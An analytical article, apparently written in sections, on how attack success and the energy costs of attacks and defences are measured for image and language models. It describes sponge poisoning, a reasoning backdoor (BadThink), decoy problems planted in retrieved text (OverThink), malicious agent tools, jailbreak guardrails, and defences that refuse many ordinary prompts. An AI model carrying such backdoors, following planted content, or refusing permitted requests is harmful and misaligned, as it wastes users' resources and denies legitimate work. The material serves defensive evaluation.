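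That much disagreement matters when attack success rates (ASRs) are low. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the judge misses a fifth of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured ASR is then 6.5%, and about three-quarters of the successes it counts are false alarms. A defence that cut the true rate to 1% would lower the measured rate only to 5.75%.

The number of attempts matters even more. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests fail however often the attacker repeats them, but the attack success rate per attempt can still be low when most attackers who keep trying eventually succeed.

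Results also depend on the prompts. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested four models on several sets of dangerous requests. On one set, every model had an ASR below 10% before any extra safety training, while two other sets produced noticeably more unsafe answers from the same models. The style of attack affected the results much more than the topic did. They report the average over attack styles, which suits a comparison of training methods, but a real attacker would use the style that works best.

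The choice of test cases matters for image classifiers too. Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of a network's training images, choosing those most likely to expose a weakness, and then tried to make the trained network return the right labels for them. They succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with an ordinary ASR of 36.8% for the same ε. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since restoring a true label is probably easier than imposing a false one, but the gap is a reason not to rely on an average over ordinary images.

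### Stating the attacker's budget

Testers can at least report how much effort an attack took. *Adversarial Frontiers* measures effort by counting every forward and backward pass through the network, so a PGD step counts as two. It builds a set of attacks for each budget of passes and compares them with AutoAttack on 13 defences. When the overall size of the change to the image was limited, the attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. When the change was measured another way, they matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of the 13 with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000.

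The number of passes measures the attacker's effort, but not how effective the attack is. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD soon stops making progress, so a large number of steps is poor evidence of a strong attack.

Multiplying the number of passes by the FLOPs in each pass gives a figure that doesn't depend on the machine. Multiplying it instead by the running time per pass and the rental price gives the cost in money. If a pass takes 5 milliseconds on a GPU that rents for $3 an hour, 4,000 passes cost less than 2 cents. With these invented figures, the two-million-gradient attack would cost about $17 per image, or much less if the GPU processed many copies at once. A thief who needs only one image could easily pay that, even though attacking 10,000 test images would be expensive for a researcher.

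Researchers disagree about whether to limit the attacker's budget. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in 24 hours. *Adversarial Frontiers* argues for a budget that testers can choose, so that those with little computing power can still get an approximate result. A fixed budget seems fair for comparing defences, as long as nobody presents the result as a guarantee against attackers with larger budgets.

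Attackers are sometimes limited by practical work rather than computing power. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) measures the work needed to disguise a fraudulent website. A change that the criminal can make within a day, such as tidying up links, counts as one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up traffic, counts as four. The minimal evasion cost is the smallest total number of units that gets the site past the detector. Four detectors had accuracies from 92.7% to 96.5% when not under attack, yet the median evasion cost was 2 units for all of them. If half the sites can get through with a single one-unit change, a better classifier can't raise the median above one unit unless the developers stop relying on that feature or make it harder to fake.

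### Curves instead of a single ε

A model that does well against small changes may do badly against larger ones. Suppose model A has a robust accuracy of 65% at an ε of 4/255 and 30% at 8/255, while model B has 60% and 40%. A would rank above B at 4/255 but below it at 8/255. In practice, when *Adversarial Frontiers* varied ε, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in one ranking.

Measuring the whole curve doesn't have to take many more runs. Some attacks search for the smallest change that makes the model fail on each image. If that change has size 5/255, the image counts as robust at every ε below 5/255 and as broken at 5/255 and above, so measuring this size once for each image gives robust accuracy at every ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* then scores each defence by the gap between its curve and the best result that any tested model achieved at each ε. The score doesn't depend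 on a single ε, but adding a model to the comparison can change it.

Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, propose the adversarial hypervolume, which uses the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Testers run PGD with several limits on how much the input can change, record the lowest confidence in the correct answer that they find at each limit, and calculate the area under those points. The measure can distinguish between two defences with the same robust accuracy. However, its main version can give a positive score to a model that the attack has fooled. With ten classes, any confidence in the correct answer above 10% adds to the score, so a model left 30% confident in the right answer and 60% confident in a wrong one still scores 0.48 out of 1. Guo and colleagues also define a version based on the gap between the two confidences, which gives 0 in this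 case.

A curve still covers only one way of measuring the change. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), an overview of the field, cites a comparison of 16 models under nine types of attack. The models did worse than random guessing when scored by their worst result across all nine types.

### Joules add up and robustness doesn't

Energy is much easier to measure than robustness. A filter that uses 3 J per query adds 3 J to the total energy per query, and measuring more queries makes the average more precise.

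Combined defences can protect less well than their separate results suggest. Suppose a guardrail stops 90% of attacks and the model behind it refuses 90%. Only 1% will get past both if their failures are independent, but an attacker can look for prompts that beat the two together. Adding a defence can even make a model less robust. An adversarially trained network had almost no robustness when combined with the defence that passes on only the strongest signals, less than adversarial training gives on its own.

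Dividing energy by robust accuracy makes the energy figure depend on the attacker's effort too. At 42 J per query and a robust accuracy of 50%, the model uses 84 J per robust answer. If somebody publishes a stronger attack that cuts robust accuracy to 5%, the figure rises to 840 J, even though the model still uses 42 J per query.

### The energy of testing

Better attacks also use energy. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues logged 735 kWh for the 270 training runs in their study and 1,524 kWh for the 1,048 safety evaluation runs. The evaluations used about as much energy as 6.3 million median Gemini prompts, even though the attack prompts were prepared in advance. Adaptive attacks, which revise each prompt in response to the model's answers, would probably have used far more energy.

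Whether this matters depends on how widely people use the model. For a service that answers a billion such prompts a day, 1,524 kWh is about 0.6% of a single day's energy. The model in the camera at the remote fence, by contrast, uses only 1,440 J a day. Testing it on 10,000 images with 4,000 passes each, at 0.5 J per pass, would take 5.6 kWh, which is as much as it uses in 38 years.

Testers can save energy by running the attacks that need the least computation first and dropping each image as soon as one succeeds. A weak defence then needs much less testing than a strong one, because only the images that survive go through every attack. Talluri also describes a screening score that takes about a thirtieth as long as PGD and ranks image classifiers in much the same order as AutoAttack. It could screen out weak defences before a full test, though researchers have validated it only on convolutional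 networks, an older design than the transformers behind language models.

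## When the attacker's target is the energy bill

An energy-latency attack aims to waste energy or time rather than cause wrong answers, so energy use is a measure of security as well as of running costs. According to *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, the attacker may want to run up a customer's bill, use up a task's budget or interrupt a service. On a battery-powered device, the attacker may want to drain the battery.

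A survey of such attacks on image models, *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026), defines the attacker's goal in the same way as for an ordinary adversarial example, but with computing costs in place of errors. For energy, the definition is:

E_hostile(ε) = max E(x + δ), with the maximum taken over every δ of size ε or less

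E is the energy the model uses on the input x after the attacker's change δ. An attack can try only some of the permitted changes, so the measured E_hostile is a lower bound on the true worst-case energy, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Why some inputs use more energy

Many models save energy by doing less work on easy inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) reviews roughly 25 attacks, most of which exploit one of the following differences between inputs.

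| What varies | Why ordinary inputs use less energy | What a hostile input does | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | The chip skips multiplications by zero | Leaves fewer zeros inside the network | The chip skips nothing |
| Early exits | The network stops at an early layer once its confidence is high | Keeps the confidence low | Every layer runs |
| Token pruning | The network drops the least informative patches of an image | Raises the scores of those patches | Every patch stays |
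| Detected objects | The detector has few candidate boxes to compare for duplicates | Creates many false objects | Set by the number of boxes the detector can produce |
| Length of the answer or reasoning | The model stops when it has finished | Delays the end | The length limit, if there is one |

Sparsity, early exits and token pruning save energy by skipping computation, and an attack can at most remove that saving. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues re-tested several sparsity attacks on ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The model used an estimated 50.57 millijoules per ordinary CIFAR-10 image, 86.59% of what it would have used with no skipping, so an attack could add at most about 15%. The most effective attack added 2%. On another set of images, one attack reduced energy use by 5%.

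Attacks can increase energy use much more in object detectors and language models. In an object detector, ten times as many boxes can require about a hundred times as many comparisons, and a language model has to run again for every extra token.

### From sponge examples to agents

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced these attacks by searching for inputs of a fixed length that made a model use the most energy. An English–German translation model used 31 times as much energy on the worst 15-character inputs as on natural text. Unfamiliar strings break into more tokens, and the attack also made the translations longer, both of which increase computation. On a task about what pronouns refer to, even random 50-character inputs used 13.5 times as much energy as natural ones, and the optimised inputs used 27 times as much.

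An attacker who can't query the target in advance is less effective. Sponge examples made for one translation model increased that model's GPU energy use 41-fold, but increased that of three other models only 1.8- to 2.8-fold. By repeatedly querying Microsoft's Azure translation service, Shumailov and colleagues found 50-character inputs that increased its response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.

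Two years later, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) moved the attack to training in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*. An attacker who controls a few of the training updates can make the trained model use more energy on every input. They found that this could almost cancel the energy savings from a hardware accelerator, and that cleaning the model might be too expensive for most users. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues measured a far smaller effect, between 0.6% and 2.4%, on two classifiers and two image datasets. The danger of sponge poisoning therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and the training settings.

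A permanent increase in energy use is fairly easy to spot on a power meter. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their answer, and *BadThink* (2025) uses a backdoor to make one produce about 10,000 tokens instead of 300 while still answering correctly.

Other attackers need no access to training. In *OverThink* (2025), the attacker plants decoy problems in text that an application will retrieve, such as a web page. The model works on the decoys and then gives the user the expected answer. Filtering, paraphrasing and guardrails against planted instructions largely failed to stop the attack.

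Agents add another way to multiply the work, because they call outside tools and feed the results back into the model. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes malicious tools that draw an agent into long chains of calls while it still completes its task correctly. *Bounded Autonomy* describes a related attack, in which padding in one tool's output stays in the agent's context and the model has to process it again at later steps. If a tool adds 5,000 unnecessary tokens and the agent makes 19 more calls, the model takes in 95,000 extra tokens. (Servers often store earlier computations, so the extra energy may be less than that number suggests.)

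The table gives some of the largest increases, along with two small ones for comparison.

| Attack | Model and hardware | Measure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge examples, Shumailov and colleagues | Translation model, GeForce 1080 Ti | 28.4 J to 875 J | 30.8× |
| The same | Short sentence classification, GeForce 1080 Ti | 2.87 J to 3.17 J | 1.11× |
| Near-uniform images, Brachemi Meftah and colleagues | ResNet-18, estimated for a chip that skips zeros | 50.57 mJ to 51.66 mJ | 1.02× |
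| *BadThink* | Reasoning model with 32 billion weights, four A100s | 0.005 kWh to 0.13 kWh | 26× |
| *OverThink* | Reasoning models answering questions about a text | Reasoning tokens | Up to 46× |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Tool-using agents in an emulator | Cost per query | Up to 658× |

The 658-fold increase is in cost, not joules, and a real agent system might stop such a chain earlier than the emulator did. The *BadThink* figures are estimated from running time and average GPU power. *DRAINCODE* (2026), an attack on models that write code, took its readings from A100 GPUs through NVML, which excludes the host's energy use.

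### Different scores for the same attack

For image models, many papers report GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations. To make results comparable, Goyal and colleagues also use a score called Attack Success:

Attack Success = (F_attack − F_min) ÷ (F_max − F_min)

F_attack is the number of GFLOPs under attack, F_min is the number without an attack, and F_max is the number for the same network without pruning. The metric gives the share of the savings from pruning that the attack removes, although its name suggests the share of attempts that succeed. It was applied to DeSparsify, an attack that makes small changes to each image, on three token-pruning methods.

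| Pruning method | GFLOPs without attack | GFLOPs under attack | Increase | Attack Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.70 | 4.60 | 24% | 100% |
| ATS | 3.10 | 4.20 | 35% | 73.3% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 45% | 43.4% |

Ranking the pruning methods by Attack Success reverses their ranking by percentage increase. AdaViT saves the most computation before an attack, so one can add a lot of work and still leave more than half of the saving. AdaViT also has the lowest GFLOPs under attack, which is probably the figure that matters most to someone choosing a pruning method.

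GFLOPs can also understate energy use. Goyal and colleagues cite increases of about 37% in memory and 72% in energy for DeSparsify. The energy increase is well above any of the GFLOPs increases, but the comparison is rough because they don't say which pruning method the 72% refers to.

Token counts, by contrast, tend to overstate the increase in energy. In *BadThink*, tokens rose 33-fold and energy 26-fold, so energy per token fell from about 60 J to 47 J. A benchmark that reported only joules per token would make the attacked model look more efficient. Chung and colleagues use joules per token on a fully loaded server, which suits comparing hardware but not measuring this kind of attack. Vellaisamy and colleagues recommend that operators monitor energy per request as well.

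Latency is easy to measure from outside, but it includes network delays and time spent waiting for other users' requests. It can also understate the damage. In tests by Shumailov and colleagues, the factor by which energy use increased was 1.15 to 1.62 times the factor by which time increased.

The more an attack lowers accuracy, the more easily someone might notice it. SlowFormer, which puts the same small patch on every image, cut accuracy by 76 to 78 percentage points, so an ordinary robustness test would catch it. DeSparsify cut accuracy by no more than 1.2 points in the same comparison. A model could therefore have excellent robust accuracy and still be vulnerable to an attack on its energy use.

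Standard reporting for language models is at an early stage. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose reporting output length, latency, GPU and memory utilisation, and throughput. They don't include energy, though testers who can already read GPU utilisation could easily add joules per request. For agents, *Clawdrain* (2026) points out that evaluations rarely separate resource use from whether the agent finished its task and got the right answer.

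### Two energy figures instead of one

Even ordinary queries differ widely. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy figures for AI, gives 0.34 Wh as its reference value for a short chat answer and 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh for the latter. Since attackers can choose the most expensive inputs they find, a model needs at least two figures, one for ordinary inputs and one for hostile inputs under a stated attack. If a share p of the queries is hostile, the expected energy per query is:

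E_expected = (1 − p) × E_ordinary + p × E_hostile

Suppose an ordinary query uses 1 J, a hostile one uses 30 J, and 1% of queries are hostile. The average energy per query is then 0.99 + 0.30 = 1.29 J, and hostile queries account for 23% of it.

A median would hardly change in this example, because 99 of every 100 queries still use 1 J. Some companies publish medians. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, but the figures from Microsoft (0.31 Wh) and Google (0.24 Wh) are medians. An attack could add a great deal to either Microsoft's or Google's electricity use without changing its median much.

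Nobody knows p in advance, and an attacker can change it, so it is more useful to publish E_ordinary and E_hostile separately and let readers try their own values of p. An energy benchmark that uses only ordinary inputs in effect sets p to zero, which favours models that adapt their computation to the input. For example, A-ViT uses 3.70 GFLOPs on ordinary images and 4.60 under attack. A hypothetical network that always used 4.00 GFLOPs would score worse than A-ViT on such a benchmark, but would use less computation on average if more than a third of the images were hostile.

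For a battery, p can be close to 1. Suppose the camera at the remote fence uses token pruning, and someone leaves a printed pattern in view that raises the camera's energy use per image by 72%, from 0.5 J to 0.86 J. The battery then lasts 14.5 days instead of 25, which leaves half a day to spare for an owner who visits every two weeks.

### What limits do to usefulness

Shumailov and colleagues recommend that designers plan for worst-case energy use and set a limit on it. In a token-pruning model, the limit can be a maximum number of image patches at each layer. With such a cap, the DeSparsify attack raised the computation of ATS to 3.17 GFLOPs instead of 4.20. However, a complex image may need more patches than the cap allows, and the model then loses useful detail.

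Another defence filters the image before the model processes it. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) slightly resizes each image at random, smooths it and compresses it. On a small vision transformer with ATS, this reduced the share of savings lost to DeSparsify from 60.6% to 7.5%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.5% to 76.5%. The filters also raised computation on ordinary images from 3.12 to 3.16 GFLOPs. Under the expected-energy formula, with GFLOPs in place of joules, the defence saves computation only if more than about 5% of images are hostile, not counting the energy used by the filters themselves.

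For language models, the usual way to limit the energy an attack can use is to cap output length. Suppose a batch of prompts uses a fixed 1,000 J plus 10 J for each token of answer length. Answers of 300 tokens then use 4,000 J. An attack that reaches a cap of 10,000 tokens uses 101,000 J, about 25 times as much. Lowering the cap to 1,000 tokens limits the attack to 11,000 J, less than three times as much as the 300-token answers.

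The lower cap would also cut off many answers to honest users. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used an average of 2,973 reasoning tokens per question before 826 tokens of output. In one simple word puzzle, it reached the correct answer within a few hundred tokens, then kept rechecking for more than 5,000 tokens until the connection timed out and the user got no answer.

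Shorter reasoning is often possible without a cut-off. When the same model received 15 questions at once, it used 689 reasoning tokens per question, with little effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite a training method that cut tokens by up to 40.9% and raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.3%. They caution that most such methods are designed to save energy on ordinary queries, so a lower average is weak evidence of how far an attacker could still lengthen the reasoning.

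A cap on each answer doesn't limit the total energy used by an agent that can make any number of calls. Its operator needs a budget for the whole task, including tool calls and everything the model has to process again. This budget limits the energy bill, but an attacker who uses it up stops the agent before it finishes the user's task.

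## What defences cost in energy

A cap on output length is unusual among defences because it saves energy. Most defences use extra energy, either once, while developers train the model, or again on every query. To compare the two, developers can divide the training energy among the queries that the model goes on to answer:

Extra energy per query = extra training energy ÷ number of queries + extra inference energy

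Suppose adversarial training adds 500 kWh to the training of an image classifier and nothing to its inference. The added energy averages 0.05 Wh per query over 10 million queries and 0.0005 Wh over a billion. A guardrail like the one in the earlier example doesn't need this extra training, but it uses 0.024 Wh on every query, so its total use exceeds 500 kWh after about 21 million queries.

The number of queries should include only those made to the version of the model that the extra training produced. If developers retrain the model every month, each retraining uses another 500 kWh, which must be spread over that month's queries alone. The formula also gives every joule equal weight. That makes sense for a company with one electricity bill, but the camera at the remote fence runs on a 10 Wh battery, which training does not drain. The camera's owner would accept a large increase in training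 energy for a small saving per image.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training takes one forward pass per image, to get the network's answer, and one backward pass, to get the gradient. Adversarial training with k steps of PGD takes a forward and a backward pass for each step, then one more of each to learn from the altered image. It therefore needs about k + 1 times as many passes, or 11 times as many with the usual 10 steps.

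The increase in arithmetic is a little smaller. When a network is learning, the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it calculates a slope for every weight as well as for the signals between layers. An attack step doesn't need the slopes for the weights, so its backward pass takes only about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the arithmetic this way for TRADES, a common version of adversarial training in which the network learns from the original and the altered image together.

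| Work for one image | Arithmetic, in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Ten attack steps | 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 |
| The network's scores for the original image, which the attack uses | 1 |
| Learning from both images | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Total for TRADES | 27 |

TRADES therefore takes 9 times as much arithmetic as ordinary training. Training on the altered image alone would, by the same count, take as much as 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times as much as ordinary training. These figures are in FLOPs rather than joules, but FLOPs track energy use best in large-scale training.

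Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, studied how much robustness all this computation buys. They trained 320 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network, the number of attack steps and the length of training, among other settings. Their most demanding setup took more than 16 days on four GPUs, which would be about 460 kWh if each GPU drew 300 W. At each level of compute, they took the network with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack and fitted two power laws:

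Robust accuracy ∝ compute^0.01

CO2 emissions ∝ compute^0.95

Using ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02 (10^0.01) and emissions by about 8.9 (10^0.95). For example, a robust accuracy of 50% would rise to about 51%.

For the emissions law, Debenedetti and colleagues sampled GPU power with nvidia-smi during training, multiplied it by the running time and a PUE of 1.58, and converted the result to emissions at 566 grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia-smi is fairly reliable over complete training runs. The estimates leave out the host's energy, but this wouldn't change the law's exponent if the host used a constant share of the total.

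The accuracy law is much less certain. With its exponent rounded to 0.01, raising robust accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute. With an exponent of 0.014, which also rounds to 0.01, it would take about 60,000 times. The study's best network reached 60.14%, although other researchers had already reached 71%. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published network with a robust accuracy of 63.58%. They used the same settings, as far as they could tell, but got 59.92%. On their own curve, that gap corresponds to a 375-fold difference in compute. Details of the training method mattered more than scale in these experiments.

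Bartoldson and colleagues got a more optimistic result a few months later. Debenedetti and colleagues had added at most a million synthetic images to the training data, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues used up to 300 million and increased the amount of data along with the size of the network. They fitted the loss, a measure of the network's error on both ordinary and attacked images, with this equation:

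Loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B and E are constants. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The first two terms shrink as developers add weights and data, but E is a lower limit that more compute cannot reduce.

With the most realistic images used, the equation implies that raising robust accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 100 times the compute instead of five million times. The two studies' estimates are closer at the top of the range. Near the later study's best robust accuracy, 73.71%, another tenfold increase in compute would add about 2.4 percentage points according to the newer equation and 1.7 according to the older one.

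The studies also differ on whether accuracy levels off below 100%. A power law for accuracy rises slowly but eventually passes 100%, which is impossible. The newer equation levels off at about 90%, even with perfectly realistic training images. To test this ceiling, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They and GPT-4 together could not reliably identify 727 of them, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Assuming people would correctly identify every image the network did, human accuracy on the whole test is also about 90%. Some of the remaining errors therefore come from a flaw in the test, and energy used to remove them would be wasted.

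Both studies conclude that more compute alone won't solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy on these small photographs would take about 10^30 FLOPs, or 25,000 of the fastest GPUs running for 3,000 years. At 700 W each, the GPUs would use about 460 billion kWh, as much as answering a billion median Gemini prompts a day for 5,000 years.

Using the same compute better is more promising. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, about a percentage point higher than an earlier network with 267 million weights and the same training compute. The smaller network also does less than a third of the arithmetic for each image. Their equation suggests that developers can usually halve the size of a network without losing robustness by training it on more images, which takes about 10% more training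 compute.

Whether that saves energy overall depends on how many images the network processes. Suppose the extra 10% of training uses 50 kWh and the smaller network saves 0.25 J per image. The savings offset the extra training after 720 million images. One camera that examines an image every 30 seconds would take almost 700 years to process that many, but 10,000 such cameras would take 25 days.

### Voting against poisoned data

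Some defences against data poisoning need little extra energy for training but a great deal for inference. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into k groups, trains a separate network on each group and takes a majority vote of the networks' predictions. An attacker who plants a few images can corrupt only the networks whose groups contain those images.

Losada and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, a small image classifier, after poisoning 5% to 40% of the data. With 15 groups, accuracy stayed around 80%. The errors the attacker wanted stayed below 1% when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but reached 28% when 40% was poisoned. With 500 groups, accuracy fell to about 50% because each network had only about 100 images to learn from.

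A run with 500 groups used over 200 Wh more than one with 15, an increase of just over 10%, so each run must have used roughly 2 kWh. The poisoning rate had no clear effect on energy, as one would expect, because a computer does the same work on a poisoned image as on a clean one.

The 200 Wh is the difference between two settings of the defence, so it doesn't show how much energy the defence adds. Losada and colleagues compared the defended model's accuracy with an undefended model's, but they don't report the undefended model's energy use. The defence may well add little to the training energy, because fifteen networks that each learn from a fifteenth of the images do about as much arithmetic in total as one network that learns from all of them. This would explain why 33 times as many networks used only about 10% more energy.

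Inference is different because every query has to go through every network. If one network used 0.1 J per image, going from 15 networks to 500 would add 48.5 J per image. After 15,000 images, the extra inference energy would exceed the 200 Wh difference in training energy.

Losada and colleagues compared only two values of k, and their Scaphandre readings have the weakness of all per-program figures. Their work is still one of the few measurements of the energy used by a defence against poisoning. *Understanding the Energy vs. Adversarial Robustness Trade-Off in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2021) had already addressed the energy question for deep networks in general.

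### Defences for language models, in joules

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six small open language models and reported energy use in joules for nearly every combination. They measured energy on ordinary chat prompts, and safety by counting how many harmful requests from the XSTest test set the model accepted. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights.

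| Defence | How it works | Energy per prompt | Change | Harmful requests accepted | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3,005 J | | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| SmoothLLM | Answers several altered copies of the prompt | 17,883 J | +495% | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Intention Analysis | Works out the user's intention first | 3,868 J | +29% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that looks statistically odd | 3,265 J | +9% | 7.0% | 42.9% |
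| Self-Defend | Checks the request for harm before answering | 3,259 J | +8% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama Guard | A second model checks the answer | 2,988 J | −1% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Self-Reminder | Adds a safety instruction to the prompt | 2,768 J | −8% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

SmoothLLM seems to give very little benefit for the extra energy it uses. It used about six times as much energy as the undefended model, with ratios from 5.8 to 6.3 across all six models, and the drop from 7.5% to 7.0% is about one prompt in 200.

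But this is the wrong test for SmoothLLM, which is designed to stop jailbreaks that fail when a few of their characters change. The XSTest requests are harmful but plainly worded and contain no jailbreak, so altering them slightly makes little difference. The results show how much energy SmoothLLM adds to everyday use, but not how well it protects against the attacks it is meant for.

The sixfold increase in energy use might also be smaller on another system. The model's total response time rose sixfold too, which suggests that it processed the copies one after another. Processing them as a batch would let them share each fetch of the weights from memory, which could save a lot of energy on a lightly used machine. The saving would probably be smaller on a busy server, which already fills its batches with other people's queries.

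Several defences used less energy than no defence at all, mostly because the answers were shorter. Energy use also fell as defences were added on Kaczmarek's rover chip, but there the reason was less activity inside the network. With Self-Reminder, Llama's answers were 10% shorter and used 8% less energy, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 81% to 48%. A defence's energy use therefore needs to be reported with a measure of usefulness.

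With the perplexity filter, average energy rose by 9%, even though the filter refused 43% of ordinary prompts before they reached the model. The average prompt also became longer, from 67 to 77 tokens, although this kind of filter adds no text. The most likely explanation is that the averages leave out the refused prompts, which were probably shorter than the rest. If so, energy per incoming prompt fell by more than a third, but only because so many prompts were refused.

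Token counts are a poor substitute for energy measurements, as Llama Guard shows. It processes the exchange along with a list of forbidden topics, which raised the number of input tokens from 67 to 789. Across five models, Zhang and colleagues measured energy use with Llama Guard at between 2% below and 4% above that of the undefended model. These readings don't support their decision to rank it, because of the extra tokens, with SmoothLLM among the defences with the largest overhead. Processing an input token takes far less energy than generating an output token. In the measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues, processing prompts and setting up used about 0.02 J per input token. At that rate, 720 extra tokens would use 12 to 15 J, too little to notice beside 3,005 J. API customers who pay by the token would still pay more.

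Zhang and colleagues don't name the instrument they used to measure energy or say which components it covered. Dividing energy by response time gives an average power of 86 to 247 W for the undefended models. The server had eight GPUs, each rated at 300 W, so the readings probably cover one GPU and leave out the host. Leaving out the host matters little for SmoothLLM, which repeats the whole job, but it would understate the energy use of a filter that ran on the host processor.

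### Small filters in front of large guardrails

Guardrails are often language models themselves. Current ones have between 1 and 9 billion weights and take seconds per check on an ordinary processor, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), so operators usually run them on GPUs. To save energy, an operator can put a small filter first and send only the doubtful prompts to the large guardrail. The average energy is then:

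E_average = E_small + q × E_large

Here q is the share of prompts that the small filter passes on to the large guardrail. If the small filter uses 1 J per prompt, the large guardrail uses 50 J and q is 2%, the average is 2 J per prompt. An attacker who sends only prompts that the small filter cannot classify with confidence could raise the average to 51 J. It is worse if the small filter misclassifies a prompt with high confidence, because the prompt then never reaches the large guardrail.

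Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*. They trained simple classifiers on how often words and letter combinations occur in a prompt, and compared them with neural networks on a GPU. The test attacks came from the same collections as the training examples, from collections not used in training, or from the original collections with disguised spelling, such as "4" for "a".

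| Classifier | Runs on | Time per prompt | Price per million prompts | Familiar attacks caught | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (word-based) | Ordinary processor | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 95.5% | 27.0% | 91.2% |
| LightGBM | Ordinary processor | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | 95.9% | 26.0% | 94.2% |
| Mamba-130M | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | 95.6% | 97.5% | 94.2% |
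| Gemma-2B | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | 97.1% | 66.5% | 55.7% |

The simple classifiers do well on familiar attacks, even with disguised spelling, but miss almost three-quarters of the unfamiliar ones. Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline that uses a list of suspicious patterns first, LightGBM second and Mamba third. Only 1.9% of familiar prompts reached the GPU, compared with about 20% of prompts in the unfamiliar set. In the unfamiliar set, LightGBM confidently classified 72% of the attacks as harmless, and the pipeline as a whole missed around 60% of them.

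Mamba's 97.5% score is less impressive than it looks because the unfamiliar set contained 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts. The published scores imply that Mamba flagged about 40 of those 100. A guardrail with that rate of false alarms would be unusable on a real service, where nearly all prompts are harmless.

None of these figures is in joules. Majhi and colleagues calculated prices by multiplying the time per prompt by a machine's hourly rent, which covers much more than electricity. LightGBM costs less than half as much as Mamba but takes twice as long, so it saves energy only if the processor draws less than half the GPU's power. The SVM takes a seventh of Mamba's time, so it almost certainly saves energy.

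Another way to save energy is to reduce the computation a large guardrail does. Some guardrails write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which requires many output tokens. *RealGuard* (2026) keeps the reasoning inside the network. It reaches a decision in 27 to 57 milliseconds, 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than a guardrail with written reasoning, and is slightly more accurate. Energy use probably fell by a large factor too, but these figures measure only time.

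### What developers report for their own services

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a guardrail in commercial use. The company protects its Claude models with classifiers trained on examples that other models generate from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer. *Exstill* (2026), which collects several developers' figures, reports that the first version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and added a 23.7% overhead to inference.

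The 23.7% is an estimate from token counts. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic took 1,000 exchanges from its production traffic, worked out how many tokens each classifier would read and write, and calculated the overhead from those averages. This method has the same weakness as the token counts for Llama Guard, because a model uses much less energy to read a token than to write one, and the output classifier writes none. The true increase in energy could therefore be quite different.

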